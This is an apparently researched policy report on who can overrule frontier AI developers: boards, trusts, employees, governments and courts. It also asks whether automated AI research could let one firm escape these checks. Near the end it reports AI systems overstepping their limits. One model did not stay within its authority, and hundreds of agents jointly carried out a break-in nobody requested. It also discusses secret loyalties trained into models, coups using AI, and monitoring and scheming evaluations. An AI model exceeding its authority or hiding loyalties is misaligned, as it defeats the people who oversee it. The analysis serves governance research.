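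California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but it lets them change a framework if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company can therefore lawfully replace a promise to pause, but it has to do so publicly.

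## Who can overrule the people who run these companies?

Even if an executive can lawfully rewrite a promise to pause, someone else may be able to overrule them. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who hire and dismiss the chief executive. None of the five dominant developers works quite like this. The table shows who chooses the directors at each.

| Developer | Who chooses the directors | Position of other shareholders | Stock listing |
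|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | Cannot appoint or remove directors | Planned |
| Anthropic | A trust chooses four of seven; the founders have 50.1% of the votes for the rest | Have 49.9% of the votes for the rest | November 2026 |
| Google | Shareholders of its parent, Alphabet; two founders have just over half the votes | Cannot outvote the founders if the two agree | 2004 |
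| Meta | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes | Cannot outvote him | 2012 |
| SpaceXAI | Shareholders of SpaceX; Musk's shares carry extra votes | Have less say than their money would suggest | June 2026 |

Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, holds 60% of the votes because his shares carry extra votes, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. If every other shareholder voted to replace a director he supported, they would lose by 60 to 40. Nobody else inside Meta can overrule management, although a court or regulator still could, so Meta's internal governance is at level 0 for reversible control. Alphabet is slightly different because its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, no longer run the company and could replace the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, if they disagreed with him. That is a real check on Pichai,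 but it depends on two people the public did not choose.

A company can list its shares without changing who controls it. SpaceX sold $75 billion of shares in June, and Musk kept his extra votes. But a listed company must disclose serious risks to investors, who can sue if it misleads them. Outsiders therefore learn more about the company without gaining much power over it.

### Five days in November 2023

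In 2023 a nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI, and investors had no right to choose the directors. This structure was meant to let the board overrule the chief executive. The board tried to do so that November by firing Sam Altman, but he returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

1. On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They said publicly only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, heard about the dismissal just before the public did.
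2. Over the weekend, investors and senior staff pressed the board to take Altman back. The talks failed, and on Sunday night the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.
3. On Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Sutskever signed too, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.
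4. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. D'Angelo stayed on the board, joined by Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, and the other three directors who had dismissed Altman left it.

Nobody seriously disputed the OpenAI directors' legal right to dismiss Sam Altman. But OpenAI needed its researchers and Microsoft's money and data centres, and Microsoft already had rights to much of OpenAI's technology. If nine in ten employees had left, the directors would have kept control of a company with little left in it. Employees also had money at stake, because the dismissal put in doubt a sale OpenAI had been arranging that would let them sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion.

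The directors did win concessions from Altman, who returned without his board seat and agreed to an investigation. OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. The firm concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its powers after a breakdown of trust, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. He then rejoined the board.

WilmerHale found that Altman's dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, so these five days don't show what happens when directors try to stop a dangerous model. Toner gave a somewhat different account in a May 2024 podcast. She said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions, and that directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Both accounts could be true, because directors who no longer trust what the chief executive tells them can't oversee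 safety, even if no particular product worries them.

Sutskever gave more details in October 2025, when he testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Much of his evidence came from one person, Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and he had not checked it with the others involved. He thought the board had rushed because it was inexperienced, and he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge.

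Judging by this testimony, poor preparation contributed a good deal to the board's defeat. The directors might have kept more of the employees if they had had first-hand evidence, a public explanation and a successor whom the staff respected. But however well they prepared, they would still have faced Microsoft's offer.

### OpenAI's terms with two attorneys general

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025 as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. OpenAI needed approval from the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is registered, and California, where it is based, and they demanded concessions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the terms agreed with California.

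Three of the terms of OpenAI's restructure affect who can overrule Altman. The foundation alone appoints and removes the company's directors. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model, "up to and including" halting its release. The company's directors are not allowed to consider shareholders' financial interests when deciding on safety and security.

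Suppose that delaying a model by two months would cost OpenAI $5 billion in sales. Directors could weigh shareholders' loss against the public benefit on an ordinary question, but they must ignore that loss on a safety question. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, counts 20 concessions and calls this duty the most important. The duty covers everything the members of the safety committee decide, but a director could try to get around it by arguing that OpenAI needs the $5 billion to carry out its mission.

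The committee's power to halt a release should be easier to use than the power to dismiss a leader, which the directors tried in 2023. Halting a release doesn't require anyone to lose a job, and employees are less likely to resign over a late model than over losing a leader they admire. Management also can't simply abolish the committee, because it promised two state officials to keep it. On paper, this arrangement is close to level 4 on the scale of acceptance.

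Whether the committee would use the power is much less certain. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the foundation had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including the committee's chair, did not also sit on the company's board. On a foundation board of nine, the other seven could still serve on both, and would then be supervising decisions they had helped to make. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

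Nothing in the public record of 2026 refutes him. OpenAI announced its halts that year as company decisions, and none is known to have come from the committee, though its members may have pressed for some in private. The first clear evidence may come from Transluce, whose unpublished findings go to the committee.

State attorneys general are a further check. OpenAI must tell Delaware's attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance, and California's is already suing the company over the Hugging Face attack. When OpenAI lists its shares, new investors will gain no power over the directors if the foundation keeps its exclusive right to appoint them. But a fall in the share price would hurt employees who own shares, and in 2023 employees' threats to quit helped get Sam Altman reinstated after the board fired him.

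### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation for longer, but its founders did not think that was enough. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says that this legal form allows directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them answer to the public. The company therefore created a trust with five trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, calls it a "purpose trust". Most trusts benefit particular people, but the trustees of this one must serve Anthropic's public mission.

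The trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. It cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes, and it has no announced power to stop a model. If the trustees wanted to halt a release over Amodei's objection, they would have to persuade the directors they had chosen or replace them with people who agreed. Those directors could then overrule or dismiss him. The trustees are entitled to advance notice of some important decisions, which gives them a chance to act in time.

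The trust's majority on Anthropic's board was only four to three, so a single vacancy could end it. Anthropic had announced that the trust's directors made up most of the board when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. By 7 October, one of the trust's board seats was vacant. loops (2026) points out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that this left three directors on each side, and that under the charter at the time Amodei, as Anthropic's chief executive, could break a tie. If the trust's directors had voted to stop a release that month and the others had opposed them, Amodei would have had the deciding vote on whether to overrule his own decision.

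Critics have worried for longer about who can change Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under the original arrangement, a sufficiently large majority of shareholders could alter the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that outsiders can't judge the trust's independence without knowing how large that majority must be. The trust agreement is not public. Requiring 85% of the votes would protect the trustees from almost any investor revolt, while a much lower threshold might leave them dependent on two or three large shareholders.

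### What Anthropic's listing changed

Anthropic's initial public offering gave new shareholders little control over the company. The shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Anthropic sold them at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the most of any initial offering, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the sale, the seven founders hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. They hold it through a company in which each founder has one vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If that company decides by simple majority, four founders can outvote all public shareholders combined on those matters.

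Employees other than the founders received another special class of shares, which lets them vote on a few matters. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that founders and employees can together overrule the trust. In 2023, OpenAI's popular chief executive and his staff undid a board decision by threatening to leave, and Anthropic's founders and employees could do something similar by voting.

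That may be a sensible protection, since five trustees with no stake in the company could badly misjudge it, and somebody has to be able to correct them. But if the trustees think a model is too dangerous and the founders disagree, which is the case that matters most here, the final decision could rest with people who built the model and own shares in the company that sells it. The trust is therefore closer to level 3 than to level 4.

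Anthropic's founders can lose their control, but the process takes about a year and a half, which is a long time in this industry. If fewer than three of them remain in their joint company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' and employees' special shares disappear, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so no single annual vote could replace most of it. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) notes that large American companies have mostly moved away from such boards because they make directors less responsive to shareholders. It also reports that Anthropic has used an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on the committee that nominates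 directors.

Anthropic is under financial pressure from its spending commitments as well as from its shareholders. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it received the proceeds of the listing, so it could afford a pause of several months. It probably could not afford a pause of several years, because it can hardly meet the later payments unless its sales keep growing.

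On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make models safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The founders' votes make that promise easier to keep, since impatient investors can't remove him for it, but those votes would also make him harder to remove if he broke it.

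### Employees as a check

Employees know more about unreleased models than trustees or shareholders do, and they are hard to replace. The strongest example of their collective power is the 2023 letter from OpenAI employees, but its signatories were defending the chief executive against the board that was meant to supervise him.

Employees can also oppose a company's leaders. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company helped the American military analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. In response, Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out work on weapons. Employees had no means of holding Google to that pledge, which it dropped in 2025.

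"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026, was easier for managers to accept than the 2023 letter, and developers endorsed it. An endorsement is a promise at level 1, but it may help employees later because they can remind the company of it when a deadline approaches. The 2023 letter had more force because it combined a demand with a deadline of sorts and a threat that Microsoft's job offers made credible.

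That offer also shows the limits of relying on staff, who are probably a better check on unpopular decisions than on profitable ones. An engineer who objects to a release needs somewhere else to work, colleagues who agree with her, and enough savings to risk her shares. If her shares are worth $3 million and a halt would reduce their value by a third, it would cost her $1 million, which gives her a reason to hope that the safety team is wrong.

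### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Governments can overrule a developer whatever its shareholders and employees think. The hardest test so far is a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic had a $200 million agreement with the department and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. It refused to allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department demanded that it allow "all lawful use", and Anthropic refused.

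On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk. His department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and forbade contractors to use them in work for the military, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The label usually applies to foreign adversaries. Thubron's *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* reports that Anthropic was apparently the first American company to receive it.

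The government relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and it got opposite results.

| | Federal court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement statute | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
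| Did Anthropic's limits qualify? | No, because it was openly enforcing a contract | Yes, because it trained Claude to refuse some tasks |
| Free speech | The government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic | The court rejected Anthropic's claim |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The Washington court had already refused in the spring to suspend the ban while the case continued, reasoning that Anthropic's losses were mainly financial, while the government was buying equipment during a war. In September, the majority held that a company can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive, because what matters is the effect on the product. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version of Claude once it was in use, but the judges thought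 it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. They also cited times when Claude had refused the government's requests, although Anthropic had later resolved those problems.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he had skipped the notice and the chance to reply that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The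 D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The ban that the Washington judges upheld remains in force until a court rules otherwise.

### Who should set the limits?

The government has a serious case. Voters can't remove Anthropic's founders as they can a president, and the company's share structure shows that hardly anyone else can either. A general who plans an operation around software needs to know that it will work. If every supplier could add its own conditions, military policy would depend partly on the consciences of a few executives. A think tank allied with Trump has also used Anthropic's warnings about the dangers of frontier AI to argue against the company, according to Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*.

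Anthropic's best reply is that the department knew about the limits and could have bought a different model. Forbidding contractors to use Anthropic's products on any department work was a much heavier measure, and the California court thought its purpose was punishment. Anthropic's supporters in the Washington case include Leon Panetta, a former director of the CIA, and a group of Catholic theologians (Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

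The Washington ruling could reach well beyond this dispute. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, such as requests for instructions on making a biological weapon. If such training counts as manipulation, a defense secretary could treat almost any safeguard as a supply chain risk. The secretary would still have to find that removing the supplier was necessary for national security and that no milder measure would be enough, but the September decision suggests that judges will not examine those findings very strictly. A developer that wants military contracts now has a reason to build fewer limits into its models.

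Most of the checks discussed so far would let an outsider inspect a model or stop it, but the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to permit more. Anthropic has not resisted every form of outside control. In June, when the government ordered it to cut off access to Claude Fable 5, it complained but obeyed. A company that resists to protect itself usually keeps something, such as a secret, a release date or the revenue from a product. Anthropic lost a contract and other military business when it refused the Pentagon in February. It may have gained customers and recruits who admired its stand, but it could not have counted on that.

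None of this makes a private company a good permanent judge of what the military may do. The founders who refused domestic surveillance in 2026 could allow it in 2028, and voters could not stop them. Another developer might use the same freedom to withhold its models from an agency investigating it. Congress could settle the matter by writing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. The phrase "all lawful use" would then be much less alarming, and Anthropic would have less reason to insist on its own limits.

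## Would these checks hold if one developer pulled far ahead?

Legal limits and contracts with evaluators restrain a company only while someone can enforce them. At present, developers still depend on engineers who can resign, customers who can leave, investors who can sell and suppliers who can withhold chips. A very large lead could weaken these threats, as the two-firm example suggested, and some researchers think AI itself could create such a lead.

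Two works give detailed versions of the argument: *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), from the evaluator Apollo Research, and *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), from the research organisation Forethought. Put together, it has five steps:

1. AI does more and more of the work of AI research, so the research speeds up.
2. The leading developer uses its best models internally before it sells them, and may stop selling them.
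3. Its lead grows where outsiders cannot see it.
4. It comes to need staff, customers and investors less.
5. People who could once withhold something from the company lose their hold over it, and whoever controls its AI may be able to seize power.

Direct evidence supports the first step and part of the second. The third is partly an assumption, and the last two are mostly predictions. The argument needs all five steps to hold. If each had an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones do, the chance of all five would be about 33%, which is still far too high to ignore.

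### How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on its own research. Its R&D Automation Index uses Epoch AI's scale, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as Claude "leading" the work, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research in February 2026 and about 26% in August. By August, Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but none of the work measured was fully autonomous.

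Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks that it found in July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how much AI had contributed. If that model overrates AI's contribution, the 26% is too high, but this bias would have to have grown much larger since February to explain the whole rise.

The slowest part of a project limits the rest, so AI leading a quarter of the work does not make research a quarter faster. Suppose that writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast. The project then takes 55% as long as before, which makes it 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double its speed. Anthropic says it has run into this limit, known as Amdahl's law. Claude writes code so quickly that human review has become the constraint, according to The Next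 Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Outside estimates of the overall effect are lower than the most enthusiastic staff claims. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess that AI had the same effect as making every employee work about 1.55 times as fast, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. Progress would speed up by less with the same number of chips, because experiments need chips as well as people.

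According to a summary by the website Globaia, METR made a higher estimate from inside Anthropic this autumn, that the pace had doubled, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Based on METR's guess about AI's share of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level, with a range of about 1.2 to 2.6.

These figures are consistent with both Anthropic's position in August that AI had not yet produced a sustained doubling of its progress and METR's view that it plausibly had. Claude Mythos 5.2 was released four days after METR's report, and the argument continued. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of gaslighting its readers about the risk from automated research.

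A one-off doubling of research speed would not leave rivals helpless. The argument that one developer could pull far ahead depends on whether faster research produces AI systems that are better at research, which then speed it up again. Stix and colleagues give a simple example of a doubling. If better algorithms normally cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, and with AI's help they cut it to a ninth, a year's progress takes six months. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is already close to a doubling, although it measures test scores instead of algorithms.

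Whether the pace would keep rising depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and each doubling of the total research done so far doubles the software's efficiency *r* times.

- If *r* is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes as long as the last.
- If *r* is 2, each takes about 71% as long as the one before, and progress accelerates until something else stops it.
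- If *r* is one half, each takes twice as long as the one before, and progress slows down even though AI does all the work.

Nobody knows *r* for frontier AI with much confidence. Stix and colleagues cite a model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson that finds accelerating growth plausible. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that existing evidence can't settle the matter and that an extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect in advance or rule out. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor without people, has not arrived and is not inevitable.

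### Using the best models internally first

For years, developers have used models internally before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, and its Voice Engine, which imitates voices, for more than a year. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that before release the models helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

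Developers have good reasons to test a model internally before selling it, but a delay hides more progress when research is faster. If research moved twice as fast, six months of internal use would conceal what used to be a year of progress.

Internal models may also have fewer safeguards. Researchers often work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. A model that helps with research may need access to the company's code, large amounts of compute and records of earlier training runs. Stix and colleagues warn that, without firm limits, such a model could even have permission to change its own training or the systems that monitor it.

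So far, the leading developers show little sign of giving up sales. Stix and colleagues expect that a company close to a decisive breakthrough might stop selling its models, because competitors can learn from a model on the market and the company could gain more by using its models as AI researchers than by selling subscriptions. But in November Anthropic cut the price of its most capable model line. OpenAI and Anthropic staff have discussed keeping future models for internal use, though mainly because those models were becoming harder to control.

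Laws still focus on the release of AI systems. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that the public can complain about a product and the company may then improve it, while internal use produces no such feedback. California's SB 53 goes a little further by requiring large developers to send a state emergency office regular summaries of any assessment they make themselves of catastrophic risk from internal use.

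Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European laws and bills and found that several use "deploy" broadly enough to include a company's own use. A regulator could therefore try to apply some existing rules to internal models, but a developer would surely contest that reading in court.

### Would rivals fall further behind?

The models on sale do not show one company pulling away. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the best models of Anthropic, xAI (now SpaceXAI), Google and OpenAI ratings between 1,503 and 1,481 on Arena in March. With a 22-point gap, voters would prefer the first to the fourth only about 53% of the time. Google's best model was well behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index in late October, but in November Claude Fable 5.2 took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS.

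These rankings are good evidence that rivals have followed quickly so far, but weaker evidence about the argument's third step, which concerns models that nobody outside the company can test.

A follower can also stay the same number of months behind while the gap in ability grows. Suppose that a company's research doubles in speed once its models reach a certain level, and that the second company is always four months behind. After the leader reaches that level, it moves twice as fast as its rival for four months. The rival then reaches the same level and speeds up too. It is still four months behind, but those four months now contain eight months' worth of progress at the old rate. With that lead, the first company could have a model that can break into well-defended networks while its rival's model still can't.

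The gap would widen further if the follower lacked the chips to speed up in the same way, and narrow if the leader's ideas leaked or its staff moved to rivals.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the main opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to change how they work. The last can take decades. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned buildings and jobs around them. On this view, a company with a highly capable unreleased model would still have to run clinical trials, win over cautious customers and satisfy regulators while its rivals caught up.

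Adoption has been quicker than that comparison suggests. The payment company Ramp found that the share of its American business customers paying for Claude rose from about 10% in early 2025 to 44.8% in November 2026, according to *Anthropic Aktie*, an article on a German stock-market site. Ramp's customers include many technology firms, and paying for a tool is much easier than reorganising a business around it, so Narayanan and Kapoor may still be right about most of the economy. Their argument is less reassuring about AI research, because a developer can use its models on its own work without anyone else's cooperation.

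### Who could still withhold something

Employees would probably lose influence first. The OpenAI staff who defended Altman in 2023 had power because the company could not carry on without them. If AI could have done their work, the few who did not sign the letter threatening to quit might have been enough to keep the company running, and the board might have won. Automation strengthens whoever controls the AI, whether that is a reckless executive or the directors trying to remove one.

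*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes metrics that could give some warning of this. One is the capital share of research spending, the part spent on things such as computers rather than people. A rising share could mean that staff are becoming less necessary, though higher chip prices would also raise it.

Employees may also see less of what their company does. Anthropic's AI agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and its live monitoring blocked about 0.002% of them, or some 20,000. IT之家 reports that other monitors flagged around 100,000 conversations a week for a closer look, and that about 50 of those reached a person. This may be a sensible way to use scarce reviewers, but employees can't raise concerns about conversations that none of them has read.

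Customers and investors still have a good deal of influence. A year of Anthropic's revenue at its latest rate would not quite cover the purchases and leases it must pay for within 12 months. Ramp's data suggest that 1% of companies provide 80% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue, so losing a few large buyers would hurt.

Stix and colleagues think income from selling AI could eventually be small compared with what a company could earn by using the AI itself. That would change whom the company depended on, but it wouldn't make the company independent. A developer that used its AI to design medicines would still need patients and hospitals to buy them.

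The developer would also need chips, electricity and a country to operate in. A data centre that draws as much power as a large city cannot be hidden or quickly moved, and a utility can disconnect it. Better software reduces the need for new chips, but the developer must still keep its existing chips running. Courts can freeze its bank accounts, and officials can arrest its executives. In June, a single government directive made Anthropic switch off its two best models for everyone.

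For these reasons, the fifth step looks weakest where it concerns governments, at least while officials are willing to act. They may become less willing if they depend on the company to defend their networks or plan military operations. A government could also share in the company's power instead of limiting it, which would leave everyone else with less protection.

### Seizing power with AI's help

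*AI-Enabled Coups* starts from the observation that nobody can seize a country alone. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep working, so their refusal is a check on anyone who tries. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could remove it:

- AI systems could replace soldiers and officials while remaining loyal to the person at the head of the institution.
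- Someone could train a secret loyalty into a model that many others use, perhaps in a way that its successors inherit.
- A small group could have sole access to a model that is far better than any other at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

The culprit could be a head of state, a general or a company executive. In a scenario from Stix and colleagues, an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next model. They begin with harmless projects but gradually start using it for their own ends, including manipulating the public. They would need very few helpers, so fewer people could talk or leave documents behind than in an ordinary conspiracy.

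No known case resembles these scenarios. They assume that armed forces will hand important work to AI, or that an attacker can overcome those that have not. They also assume that the model is both extremely capable and reliably obedient to the plotters. OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it did not stay within its authority, which would also make it unreliable for plotters. But hundreds of OpenAI's agents did work together on a break-in that nobody had asked for, so a large AI workforce acting without many human helpers is no longer entirely hypothetical.

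Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train models to refuse to help anyone, including the developer's own leaders, seize power illegally. The September ruling in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this harder because the judges treated a model's trained refusals as a possible supply chain risk.

### Checks that could be in place beforehand

A company that is far ahead has little reason to accept new limits, so the best time to agree on them is while several companies might still win. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that even powerful leaders should want protection against coups as long as they don't know who could attempt one. The table compares four kinds of check.

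| Check | Who must agree | Could the developer withdraw later? | Risk of concentrating power in a government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators during training | The developer, or legislators | Yes, unless a law requires them | Low if several bodies receive the findings |
| Rules for internal deployment | The developer, or legislators | Yes, if they are only company policy | Moderate, because officials learn early what the strongest models can do |
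| Compute reporting and chip controls | Governments, with help from chip makers and data-centre owners | No, though it could lobby for repeal | High if officials can deny or switch off chips |
| Shared control of the strongest models | The developer and everyone who shares control | Depends on the contract or law | High if one government can direct most of the others |

Evaluators need to be present during training because a secret loyalty may be very hard to find in a finished model. Apollo Research suggests that an outside assessor could examine the sensitive details of a training run and report only a conclusion, such as whether the training encouraged scheming (covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend). One team of specialists could serve many developers, but Apollo says this would work only if such assessments became normal across the industry. Apollo would benefit because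 it sells this kind of expertise, but its point is sound.

Such assessors should also check who can change a model's training without a colleague's approval, since most current evaluations look for misbehaviour by the model rather than by staff. They would have to work faster if research sped up. At twice the current speed, an audit every six months would cover as much progress as a yearly audit does now.

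For internal deployment, Stix and colleagues recommend that developers test a model for scheming before their own staff use it, limit access to those who need it, and set up a board and a separate team to supervise its use. They also recommend that companies describe each model to government agencies beforehand and prepare joint emergency plans. These recommendations are addressed to companies, which could abandon them later. Governments could offer energy and better security in exchange for compliance, but a company far ahead might no longer need either. A law could instead tie its requirements to how much of a company's research is automated. For example, it could require outside approval once AI led half of the research, as long as someone other than the company measured that share.

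Governments can track compute without asking the developer, because chips and data centres are physical and few companies make the best chips. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations and computing clusters above a certain size. Even if a developer cannot end this kind of check, a government can, as President Trump did by revoking the order in January 2025.

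Reports also give little information about how a company uses its chips. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips occasionally save a copy of the weights they are training. The developer would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors would check the copies saved on a sample of chips against those records. This could catch an undeclared training run but would not show how good the resulting model was.

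Faster research would also make fixed compute thresholds, such as the FRONTIER Act's, go out of date sooner. Stix and colleagues warn that a rapid gain from software alone might give no outward sign, because the company would not need to buy anything. Chip controls would still limit how many experiments the company could run and how many copies of a model it could use.

Chip controls can also create the problem they are supposed to prevent. They protect the leader if they stop rivals from buying hardware, and a government that can use them to shut down any data centre can decide which developers survive. An international agreement might reduce this danger. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has proposed a verifiable way for developers in several countries to slow down or pause together, arguing that a pause by one company would only change who leads. The countries involved would have to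 let foreigners inspect some of their most valuable facilities.

Shared control would mean that no person or organisation could direct the strongest models alone. For example, removing a model's safeguards might require three of five keys, held separately by the developer's management, its board's safety committee, an outside evaluator, a court and an allied government. A chief executive could not act alone, and neither could a president who controlled only one of the keyholders. But a president who could appoint the judge and threaten the management and the evaluator might obtain three keys without breaching any security system.

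Another form of sharing is to give many organisations access to equally strong models, so that defenders have tools similar to an attacker's. Anthropic does some of this by giving verified organisations access to Claude Mythos, although it chooses them and can withdraw access. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer wide access over keeping models in a few guarded centres, partly because a mistake or an abuse in any one place then does less damage. But wider access also gives criminals more opportunities, and publishing a model's weights would make that access permanent. Limiting access to rival developers, courts and legislatures would avoid some of this danger while still making it harder for a company or a president to have the only copy.
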